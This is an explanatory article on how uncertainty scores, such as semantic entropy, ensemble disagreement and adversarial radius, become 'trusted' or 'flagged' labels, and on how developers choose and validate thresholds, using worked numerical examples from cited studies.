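# Turning model-uncertainty scores into trust labels: how thresholds are set and validated

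## From an uncertainty score to a trust label

A trust label is a short verdict, such as "trusted", "check" or "unreliable", that a computer system attaches to one of its outputs. The label is usually based on an uncertainty score, a number the system computes for each output that is higher when the model is less sure. The developer picks a threshold, the score at which the label changes. Outputs that score above the threshold are "flagged" and all others are "accepted". Image classifiers, language models and scientific prediction programs all use such labels. A label's usefulness depends on how the developer set the threshold and how often outputs with each label are wrong.

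In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked the language model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B what the stard10 protein does. The model answered that it inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR, but the protein actually carries lipids. To score the answer, the researchers drew ten replies to the same question and grouped them by meaning. Three replies printed in the paper describe unrelated roles for the protein: in the cell's skeleton, in chromosome recombination and in lipid metabolism. The score, called semantic entropy, is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing and grows as their meanings diverge. For three replies with three different meanings, it is ln 3, or about 1.10. The researchers labelled the answer a "confabulation", their term for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that another run of the model may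 well produce a different one.

In the same experiment, the model answered Portugal every time it was asked which country's national music is fado, so the score was 0 and the label was "not confabulation". When it was asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, the printed replies were 1 October 1998, twice, and 1998, once. The grouping step treated the full date and the year alone as different meanings. The score for those three replies is 0.64, and a correct answer was labelled "confabulation". A threshold of 0.8 would have labelled the BSkyB answer "not confabulation" and still flagged the protein answer, so the label depends on the developer's choice of threshold as well as on the model.

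The score itself can also move while the answer stays put. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking a model for its confidence in one fixed answer can shift the number enough to change the decision at a threshold. (Many papers work with confidence in place of uncertainty. Confidence runs the other way, and the system flags whatever falls below the threshold.)

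### Counting what the threshold lets through

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions, and people check every answer and find that 200 are wrong. Checked answers like these form a calibration set, which a developer uses to choose or test a threshold. The labelling rule flags 140 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 80 | 220 |
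| Accepted | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Six rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all answers that are wrong, before any labelling | 200 of 1,000, 20% |
| Coverage | share of all answers that are accepted | 780 of 1,000, 78% |
| Accepted error rate | share of accepted answers that are wrong | 60 of 780, 7.7% |
| Detection rate | share of wrong answers that are flagged | 140 of 200, 70% |
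| False alarm rate | share of correct answers that are flagged | 80 of 800, 10% |
| Flag precision | share of flagged answers that are wrong | 140 of 220, 64% |

The detection rate is a share of all wrong answers, and the false alarm rate is a share of all correct ones, but a user does not know which answers are wrong or correct. The accepted error rate and flag precision are shares of the answers with a given label, which is all the user sees. The 60 missed errors are therefore 30% of all errors and 7.7% of accepted answers, and a developer can honestly advertise either figure. Similarly, more than a third of the flags fall on correct answers even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because correct answers outnumber wrong ones four to one.

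The rule in the table has an error rate of 7.7% among accepted answers, compared with about 20% if the 220 flagged answers were chosen at random. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a score with a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. With 80% of answers correct, a perfect ordering could accept up to 80% of them without error, so at 78% coverage the rule falls short by the full 7.7 percentage points. At 90% coverage, even a perfect ordering would accept 100 wrong answers out of 900, an error rate of 11%. Part of the rule's shortfall may be unavoidable with any score, since some inputs are inherently ambiguous.

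These rates have other names in other papers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict whether a case will end in a finding of violation, reports four rates. For the 1,000 answers, the "auto-clear rate" would be 78%, the accuracy of the cases that proceed would be 92.3%, the fraction of would-be errors caught would be 70%, and the fraction of wrong decisions that escape would be 30%.

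Some papers compute "precision" for the accepted outputs instead of the flagged ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) defines precision as the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall as the share of correct answers that are accepted. A confidence head, a component that estimates whether the model's answer is correct, had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.76. In the terms used here, its accepted error rate was 5% and its false alarm rate was 24%. A language model acting as judge had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.94, so its accepted error rate was 13% and its false alarm rate was 6%.

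The judge still had the higher F1-score, which combines precision and recall into one number (0.90 against 0.84). As the paper points out, F1 computed this way favours whichever method comes closest to accepting everything. On the 1,000 answers, a rule that never flags anything has an F1 of 0.89, only slightly below the 0.91 of the rule in the table.

Most of this vocabulary comes from research on the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the best possible rule for rejecting inputs and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Chow assumed that the probabilities behind the data were fully known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification", defined coverage and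 the risk on accepted inputs, and studied what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. They proved that for some problems, a classifier that must never err has to reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks with an algorithm that searches for a threshold to meet an error rate the user chooses. On the image collection CIFAR-10, a network that was wrong on about 6.5% of all images was wrong on only 0.9% of those it accepted, while still answering for 79% of the collection. Their later *SelectiveNet* (2019) built the reject option into the network. A survey by Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, lists abstaining alongside passing the case to another model, passing it to a human expert and informing the user. Trust labels mostly do the last of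 these, since the user still gets the answer with a label attached.

### Rank, frequency and instruction

The word "trusted" can stand for a rank ("among the least uncertain tenth"), a frequency ("95% of these are right") or an instruction ("use without checking"), and the label alone doesn't show which one the developer meant. A developer who has established the rank still needs separate evidence for the frequency, and further justification for the instruction.

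A rank is the easiest to supply. Sorting the 1,000 answers by score always gives a least uncertain tenth of 100 answers, however many of them are wrong. If 950 of the 1,000 had been wrong, at least 50 of those 100 would be wrong even if the score ranked every correct answer first. Many scores provide only a rank. Geifman and El-Yaniv required only that their score order the inputs sensibly, not that its values be probabilities.

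The wildlife-recording site iNaturalist uses the same kind of score when it suggests names for what users have photographed. A forum post in *Identification Quality On iNaturalist* gives 0.85 as an example score from the site's image model and explains that the number serves mainly to order the suggestions. The site doesn't show users the score because they would be tempted to read it as a confidence.

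Finding out how often a trust label is right requires counting. iNaturalist users see one of two messages, which a user quotes in *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions*: "We're pretty sure it's…" or "We're not confident enough to make a recommendation". The user guessed that the app switches between them at a confidence of 80% or 90%, but even the exact threshold would not have shown how often "pretty sure" is right. Scott Loarie, the site's co-director, reported in *Identification Tool Suggestions* (2017) that the app made a recommendation 77% of the time and that the recommendation was right 93% of the time. This coverage of 77% and accepted error rate of 7% almost match the 1,000-answer example, although the app achieves them partly by recommending a broader group when it cannot settle on a species.

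Such a frequency describes the whole band (the range of scores that share a label) and can be a poor estimate for individual answers. The 780 accepted answers in the example all get the same label, but 400 of them might lie far below the threshold and include 8 errors (2%), while the 380 nearer to it include the other 52 (14%).

A label that tells users whether to check an answer must reflect how much harm a mistake does and how much effort a check takes, which error counts don't measure. Suppose 95% of the answers in a band are right and a check takes one minute. If an unnoticed error wastes ten minutes, skipping checks loses an average of half a minute per answer, which is less than the time a check takes, so checking is the worse choice. If an unnoticed error wastes 100 minutes, skipping checks loses an average of five minutes per answer, so the user should check every one.

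Loarie encountered this at iNaturalist. The person who started the thread complained that wrong names were appearing in projects, and that they had nominally become an expert in groups of species they knew nothing about. Loarie wanted the 93% to be higher because the app encouraged people to tap the recommendation. Loarie considered it a separate question how accurate an identification should be before the site calls it "research grade", and users might well disagree about whether to allow one error in 100 or one in 1,000.

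Some systems word their labels as instructions. *Trust-informed Decision-Making Through An Uncertainty-Aware Stacked Neural Networks Framework* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that checks chest X-rays for COVID-19 and marks doubtful results with a "do not trust me" alert so that a physician reviews them. Users can also infer the opposite instruction, to go ahead without checking, even when nobody wrote it. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores separate passages of a model's response, warns that a reader who sees some passages highlighted may assume that somebody has checked the rest. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* recommends using confidence to decide where to focus checking, and never as a guarantee of truth.

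A user who reads a warning correctly may still not know what to do next. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared plain confidence cues with a system that also explains what is uncertain about a passage and offers ways to respond. The 18 participants checked long answers more efficiently with the explanations and options. The group was small, but the result fits the idea that a confidence cue alone doesn't tell users how to respond.

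### Calibration and discrimination

The score's calibration and discrimination determine which of these claims a developer can support. Calibration is how closely the error rate implied by a score or label matches the measured error rate. Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong outputs above correct ones. It is easy to build a score that has one property but lacks the other.

If 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and every answer has a score of 0.20, read as a 20% chance of being wrong, the scores are perfectly calibrated. They are also useless for labelling, because any threshold flags either all the answers or none. If each wrong answer instead scores 0.02 and each correct answer 0.01, the scores are very poorly calibrated, because they imply 12 errors in 1,000 (200 × 0.02 + 800 × 0.01) rather than the actual 200. Yet a threshold of 0.015 flags every wrong answer and no correct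 one.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly drawn correct one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with each tie counting as half a win. The constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and the score with values 0.02 and 0.01 gets 1.

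The four-cell table also gives an AUROC if the bettor sees only the labels. The wrong answer is flagged and the correct one accepted in 63% of draws (0.70 × 0.90), and the labels tie in 34%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. If the bettor could use the scores to break ties, it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. A published AUROC and the error rates at a given threshold therefore cannot be calculated from each other.

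Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. A developer can check a batch of answers, measure how many are wrong at each score and replace the score with that error rate, which would turn 0.02 into 1 and 0.01 into 0. This relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all score 0.20. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every confidence ruins the meaning of the numbers but leaves AUROC unchanged.

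Rabanser and Papernot found the same separation between calibration and ranking on real image and language tasks. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities, improved calibration but not the ranking. They argue that better labels require scores that rank the outputs differently. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at picking out correct answers.

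*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) deliberately leaves calibration aside and judges its signals by AUROC alone, because the confidence that models report in words is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of sampled answers can take only a few values. AUROC is a sensible way to compare signals, but it measures only how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. Before a developer can put "95% right" on a label, someone still has to count the errors among the answers that would receive it.

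## How entropy, disagreement and perturbation distance are computed

Most uncertainty scores belong to one of three families. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, or its answers, over the alternatives. Disagreement is the share of models, or of repeated runs of one model, that differ from the most common output. Perturbation scores measure how easily a change to the input alters the output. The choice between them depends partly on what the user can access. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers from language models, separates methods that need only the model's text from those that also use its probabilities or internal states. Someone who uses a commercial model over the internet often has only the text.

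### Entropy of probabilities and of meanings

A classifier gives every class a probability. The entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum runs over all K classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has an equal share. With base-10 logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.171. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 0.473, close to the three-class maximum of 0.477. The calculation costs almost nothing, because the classifier has already produced the probabilities.

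A language model makes a similar choice at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Averaging the token entropies gives a score for the whole answer, but that score also rises when there are several ways to word the same fact. Semantic entropy, the score used in the protein and BSkyB examples, reduces this problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then applies the entropy formula to the groups. A group's probability can be its share of the answers drawn. If the model reports how probable each answer was, the developer can instead add up the probabilities in the group and divide by the total for all the answers drawn.

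Suppose three differently worded answers have probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the first two mean the same thing. Counting answers gives the two meanings shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and an entropy of 0.276. Weighting answers by probability gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.244. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls the first method "histogram" semantic entropy and the second "rescaled". McCabe and colleagues found that the two were nearly the same on average, so a developer who can't see the probabilities loses little by counting.

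### Fifteen answers, worked through

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) used the counting version on questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The same model then judged which answers agreed. With base-10 logarithms, the maximum score is log 15, or 1.18, which occurs when all 15 answers have different meanings. The researchers tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, roughly half and a quarter of that maximum.

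If nine answers have one meaning and six have another, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

−(0.6 × log 0.6) − (0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.133 + 0.159 = 0.292

An 8–7 split scores 0.3001. An 11–3–1 split scores 0.317, the sum of the terms 0.099, 0.140 and 0.078. The table gives the twelve lowest scores possible with 15 answers.

| Split of 15 answers | Share of largest group | Entropy (base 10) | Label at a threshold of 0.3 |
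|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 0 | accepted |
| 14–1 | 93% | 0.106 | accepted |
| 13–2 | 87% | 0.171 | accepted |
| 13–1–1 | 87% | 0.211 | accepted |
| 12–3 | 80% | 0.217 | accepted |
| 11–4 | 73% | 0.252 | accepted |
| 12–2–1 | 80% | 0.273 | accepted |
| 10–5 | 67% | 0.276 | accepted |
| 9–6 | 60% | 0.292 | accepted |
| 8–7 | 53% | 0.3001 | flagged |
| 12–1–1–1 | 80% | 0.313 | flagged |
| 11–3–1 | 73% | 0.317 | flagged |

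The threshold accepts the 9–6 split but flags the 11–3–1 split, which has the larger majority. It also flags a question on which 12 of 15 answers agree if the other three all differ from one another. Each lone answer adds 0.078 to the score, so a few of them can push it over the threshold despite a strong majority. A rule that accepted any majority of at least 70% would accept both 12–1–1–1 and 11–3–1 and flag 9–6. Choosing between the rules requires knowing which of these questions the model more often gets wrong, which the formulas can't show.

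Fifteen answers can also form only 176 combinations of group sizes, so there are at most 176 possible scores, and the low ones are far apart. No split has a score between 0.293 and 0.300, so every threshold in that range produces the same labels. Moving the threshold to 0.301 accepts every question whose answers split 8–7. A program that rounded scores to two decimals before comparing them would also accept those questions at a threshold of 0.3.

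Entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of equal groups, so a threshold at a quarter of the maximum is less strict than it sounds. Two equal groups score log 2, or 0.301, and four score log 4, or 0.602. The threshold of 0.3 is therefore just below the score for an even split between two answers, and 0.6 is just below the score for an even split among four.

Most of the cost of semantic entropy comes from grouping the answers. Fifteen answers require 210 checks of whether one answer implies another, because each pair needs a check in both directions. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost per question at about $0.11 for the answers and $0.61 for the checks. The procedure took about six seconds when the calls ran in parallel, twice as long as a single call. Thirty answers would require 870 checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* saves computation by drawing answers to each question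 only until the estimate is precise enough.

### Votes between answers and between models

The simplest disagreement score is 1 minus the share of answers in the largest group. It is 0.40 for the 9–6 split and 0.27 for the 11–3–1 split. With n answers, it ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/n in steps of 1/n, so the maximum for 15 answers is 0.93. The score takes as much computation for sampling as semantic entropy does, and as much for grouping if the developer has to compare meanings.

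Computer programs are easier to group, because the developer can run them and compare their outputs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two voting rules for programs. Plurality voting selects the most common behaviour, while majority voting selects it only if at least half of the programs share it. On one of the paper's problems, GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time and made its most common mistake 23% of the time. Plurality voting would select the mistake, while majority voting would select nothing, consistent with the disagreement score of 0.77 (1 − 0.23).

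Some scores avoid sorting answers into strict groups. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, set out two of them. Lexical similarity adds up the word overlap between every pair of answers, so a higher value means more agreement. The spectral score treats the answers as a network in which links are stronger between answers closer in meaning. It is

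Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the answers connect. If every pair either fully agrees or doesn't agree at all, the sum equals the number of groups: 2 for the 9–6 split and 3 for the 11–3–1 split. Partial agreement gives values in between.

A trained classifier usually returns the same class each time it sees the same input, so repeating the run doesn't measure its uncertainty. Developers can instead train several separate models, called an ensemble, and count how many choose each class. If seven of ten models choose the same class, the disagreement score is 0.3. Each model needs its own training run, and every new input must be run through all of them. Training is a one-time expense, whereas a language model's extra answers cost money on every question.

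In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025), Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues built such a set for clinical data in which some recorded diagnoses may be wrong. They draw a plausible set of corrections to the records, train a model on the corrected data and repeat. They discard atypical draws, such as one that changes 30% of the records when the expected rate is 10%. They define "ambiguity" as the share of repeats in which the model's prediction for a patient differs from that patient's corrected record. If 6 of 20 repeats differ, ambiguity is 0.3. This is the same number as in the seven-in-ten vote, but it has a different meaning because ambiguity also rises when the patient's own record is in doubt.

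### How far an input can move

A perturbation score is either the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction or the share of mild changes that do not flip it.

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use the smallest change as a confidence score for image classifiers. Their robust radius is

the smallest ‖δ‖∞ for which prediction(x + δ) ≠ prediction(x)

where x is the image, δ is the change added to it and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A small radius means that the image lies close to the decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes. As with other confidence scores, the system flags whatever falls below the threshold.

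Computing the exact radius of a large network takes too long, so developers estimate it. One of Yan and Weng's methods finds a direction of change that weakens the predicted class. It doubles the size of the change until the prediction flips, then narrows down the flipping point by repeated halving. Their faster method assumes that class scores change linearly. Suppose the predicted class scores 2.0 points above a second class, and the gap shrinks by 1,000 points per unit of change. The gap closes after a change of 0.002. A third class is only 1.0 point below the predicted class, but that gap shrinks by 100 points per unit, so closing it takes a change of 0.01. The estimated radius is the smaller of the two changes, 0.002.

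Yan and Weng scored 825 images per second on two graphics processors with the straight-line method and 60 with the search, which runs the network 25 times per image. The rate was 952 with the ordinary class probability, and 18 and 6 with two older methods that measure the radius more carefully.

*Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) measures distance with an adversarial attack, a procedure that searches for a small change to an image that makes the model switch class. The boundary can be no further away than the altered image, but a better attack might find a closer crossing, so the estimate can be too large. The paper also measures "flipping frequency" by removing fine detail from an image, one frequency band at a time, until the prediction changes. It uses both measurements to sort images into "Trust" and "Non-Trust" groups.

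How distance is measured also matters. Nayak and colleagues use the straight-line distance between two images, not the largest change to any single pixel value. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by 0.002 gives a straight-line distance of 0.11. Changing one value by 0.1 gives nearly the same distance, 0.10, even though the largest single change is 50 times greater.

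*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) defines adversarial distance as the average change per pixel needed to flip a prediction, minus the amount that is normal for predictions of the same confidence. If an image flips after an average change of 0.010 and equally confident predictions usually need 0.016, its adversarial distance is −0.006, which means the prediction is more fragile than its confidence suggests. The attack needs only the model's predicted classes, so it works without access to the model's internals.

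A simpler method measures the share of mild changes that leave a prediction the same. The developer makes, say, 20 slightly noisy copies of an image, or rephrases a question 20 times, and runs the model on each version. If 17 predictions stay the same, stability is 0.85 and the uncertainty score is 0.15. The score ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/20 and requires 20 extra runs.

High stability doesn't imply a large radius. In a model that adds up the 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size, pushing every value by one unit in the harmful direction moves the total by 3,072 units. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the total by only √3,072, or about 55. Random noise must therefore be about 55 times as strong to have the same typical effect. A prediction can stay the same across all 20 noisy copies and still flip after a deliberate change too small for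 a person to see.

### What moves a score besides correctness

The maximum entropy depends on the number of options. In base 10 it is 1 for ten classes and 3 for 1,000. A score of 0.9 is close to complete indecision among ten classes but less than a third of the maximum for 1,000, though in both cases it equals the entropy of about eight equally likely classes. The effect of a threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm. At a threshold of 0.3, the 9–6 split passes in base 10, but only the unanimous and 14–1 results pass with natural logarithms, and only the unanimous ones pass in base 2.

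Drawing more answers usually raises semantic entropy, because rare meanings get more chances to appear. A meaning that the model produces one time in 20 has a 77% chance of being absent from five answers, but only a 21% chance of being absent from 30. When Dai and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five programs per problem to 2.23 with 30, and grew much more slowly after that. A threshold of 1.5 would therefore be above the average score with five programs and below it with 30.

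McCabe and colleagues likewise found that the usual ten answers give too low an entropy compared with 100 answers. They borrow a correction that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If n answers show k meanings, and f meanings appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is kn/(n − f). That gives 2 for the 9–6 split but 5 for the 12–1–1–1 split, because three meanings that appear only once suggest that further answers would reveal more. The formula fails when every meaning appears only once. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples. Corrections change the scores, so corrected scores need their own threshold.

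Changing the temperature can change the score even when the model stays the same. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature, as in temperature scaling. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.217 to 0.097. At a temperature of 2, the entropy rises to 0.276. *HACK* (2025) found that more false answers from the Mistral language models looked certain under semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

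Temperature also affects how useful the score is. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy gave better results at a temperature of 1.4 than at 0.3. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) improved semantic entropy by tuning the temperature instead of fixing it at 0.5 or 1. Token entropy may not change with temperature at all. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), commercial services typically report probabilities as if the temperature were 1, whatever value the user chose.

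Answer length distorts scores built from token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 50-token answer 0.08. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias in sequence probability and finds that several other scores also rise or fall with length.

Averaging over tokens can overcorrect for the effect of output length on uncertainty scores. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fitted lines relating uncertainty to output length for Llama 3.1 8B translating German into English. Longer translations looked more uncertain when scored by sequence probability (slope 0.445) but slightly less uncertain when scored by perplexity, which averages over tokens (slope −0.076).

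As with the BSkyB dates, the grouping step can create disagreement where none exists. Suppose all 15 answers mean the same thing, but the grouping model puts each of four unusual wordings in its own group. The score then rises from 0 to 0.41, so a threshold of 0.3 flags a unanimous answer. If the model groups different diagnoses together, the score is too low. Wienholt and colleagues list such grouping errors as a limitation of using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to group their own answers, and suggest using a separate, clinically tested model instead.

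Questions with several right answers raise entropy and disagreement even when the model makes no mistakes. If a model asked to name a noble gas answers helium, neon and argon five times each, all 15 answers are correct, but the entropy is 0.477 and the disagreement score is 0.67. McCabe and colleagues included questions with as many as 722 acceptable kinds of answer, and they describe these scores as measures of variety in meaning, not necessarily of error. Voting can also pick the wrong answer on such questions. If ten of 15 programs are correct but split 4–3–3 among three valid behaviours, five programs that share one mistake win the plurality vote.

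Perturbation scores depend on the scale of the input and on how the model was trained, but not on sampled answers. Storing pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance by 255. To see the effect of training, Yan and Weng compared a standard image classifier with one that had undergone adversarial training, in which the model learns from deliberately altered images. With adversarial training, the median radius rose from 1.67 to 4.91 for wrong predictions and from 8.91 to 33.38 for correct ones (in units of 0.0001). The radius separated wrong predictions from correct ones about equally well in both models, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.82. But a threshold of 3 in the same units would flag more than half of the standard model's errors and accept more than half of the other model's.

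### Why a raw threshold belongs to its set-up

Even with identical settings, the same threshold can keep different numbers of questions for two language models. At a threshold of 0.3, Wienholt and colleagues kept 334 of 706 questions for GPT-4o and 499 for GPT-4.1, although the two models had similar accuracy over all the questions. They recommend calibrating the threshold separately for each model.

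Expressing the threshold as a fraction of the maximum entropy doesn't solve the problem, because the same fraction requires different levels of agreement depending on how many answers are sampled. Li, Fang and colleagues sample five answers per question in their benchmark, so the maximum base-10 entropy is log 5, or 0.699. A quarter of that is 0.175, and since a 4–1 split scores 0.217, only unanimous answers pass. With 15 answers, a quarter of the maximum is 0.294, so a 9–6 split passes with only 60% of the answers in agreement.

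Nayak and colleagues rescale distances so that the nearest image in a dataset scores 0 and the farthest scores 1. An image at a distance of 0.2 then scores 0.2 in a dataset whose distances run from 0.1 to 0.6, but 0.5 in one whose distances run from 0.1 to 0.3. Adding one extreme image can change the other images' scores even though the model stays the same.

A threshold of 0.3 can therefore be interpreted only alongside the method used to compute the scores, such as base-10 entropy over 15 answers sampled from GPT-4o at a temperature of 1.0 and grouped by GPT-4o. A developer who changes any part of that method has to score a new batch of checked outputs to find out which outputs the threshold now accepts and what share of them are wrong.

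## Rules for choosing a threshold

Developers commonly choose a threshold in one of six ways. They can set it at a fixed point on the scale, use a percentile of past scores, maximise the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, require a minimum detection rate, limit the error rate among accepted outputs, or weigh the cost of errors against the cost of checks. Because these rules use different criteria, they can produce six different thresholds from the same scores and errors.

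Suppose a system gives 1,000 outputs a score from 0 to 1. People check all of them and find that 100 are wrong.

| Score | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 18 | 36% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
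| 0.9–1.0 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The threshold can only fall on a boundary between two rows, which keeps the arithmetic simple. When a rule requires a certain rate, the table below gives the highest threshold that meets it, because that threshold flags the fewest outputs.

| Rule | Question it settles | Setting used here | Threshold | Flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accepted error rate |
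|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required detection rate | How many of the errors must we catch? | at least 95% | 0.1 | 700 | 97% | 67% | 1.0% |
| Cost ratio | When is a check worth its price? | probability of error above 5% | 0.2 | 500 | 91% | 45% | 1.8% |
| Required accepted error rate | How often may accepted outputs be wrong? | at most 3% | 0.3 | 350 | 82% | 30% | 2.8% |
| Youden's index | Where is detection furthest above false alarms? | none needed | 0.4 | 250 | 74% | 20% | 3.5% |
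| Fixed fraction | Which part of the scale counts as high? | upper half | 0.5 | 170 | 62% | 12% | 4.6% |
| Percentile | Which scores are unusually high? | 95th percentile | 0.7 | 50 | 30% | 2% | 7.4% |

The reviewers get from 50 to 700 outputs, depending on the rule. The order of the rules in the table depends on the settings. If the developer required a detection rate of 80% instead of 95%, for example, that threshold would move from 0.1 to 0.3.

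### Rules that use only the scores

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the scale, since the developer can choose it before seeing any data. Wienholt and colleagues, for example, tried entropy thresholds at about a half and a quarter of the maximum for medical images. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) divides a whole scale into ten classes of equal width, which its prompt offers a language model for rating its confidence in an answer. The classes run from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

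The developer still has to count errors to learn the error rate for each label. In the invented table, a threshold at the midpoint of the scale happens to separate a row with 15% errors from a row with 20% errors.

A developer can choose a threshold by testing several candidates against known outcomes. Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Uncertainty Quantification in Segmenting Tuberculosis-Consistent Findings in Frontal Chest X-rays*, for a program that outlines signs of tuberculosis. They tried uncertainty thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and at each one measured the program's accuracy, precision and overlap with a radiologist's outlines. These measures barely changed up to 0.7 and fell after that, so the researchers chose 0.7 and proposed sending anything above it to an expert. This method finds where performance starts to fall, but it doesn't establish that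 performance below that point is good enough. The researchers also say the right threshold depends on the data and the application, and recommend setting it with expert guidance.

A percentile threshold is based on the distribution of scores. In the example, 950 of the 1,000 outputs score below 0.7, so 0.7 is the 95th percentile. The developer knows in advance that this threshold will flag about 5% of similar outputs, which is useful when reviewers have time for only 50 in every 1,000. But a percentile only ranks outputs by score, and in the example this threshold misses 70 of the 100 errors.

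*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the 95th or 99th percentile of validation scores as the threshold for tasks that have no agreed limit on error. In the example, the 99th percentile is 0.9, which flags ten outputs and catches eight errors. The paper's score comes from a network that expresses each prediction as a size and a direction. The direction is a list of numbers whose geometric length should be exactly 1. The score is the predicted size multiplied by the difference between that length and 1. For a predicted size of 10 and a direction of length 0.97, the score is 10 × 0.03, or 0.3.

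For tasks with a known tolerance, Choi and colleagues use the tolerance itself as the threshold. They show that the true error is at least about as large as the score if the network predicts the size accurately. If the largest acceptable error is 0.2, an output with a score of 0.3 almost certainly has too large an error. A low score does not rule out a large error, because a direction with length 1 scores 0 even when it points the wrong way.

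Some systems set percentile thresholds on a predicted error instead of a raw score. *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (Potts, Hackney and colleagues, 2026) estimates nitrogen oxide emissions for 57 turbines, only one of which has emissions measurements. A second model predicts the size of the first model's error from four signals, including the first model's uncertainty and the input's distance from the training data. The distribution of these predicted errors on checked data sets the limits for "high", "medium" and "low" trust.

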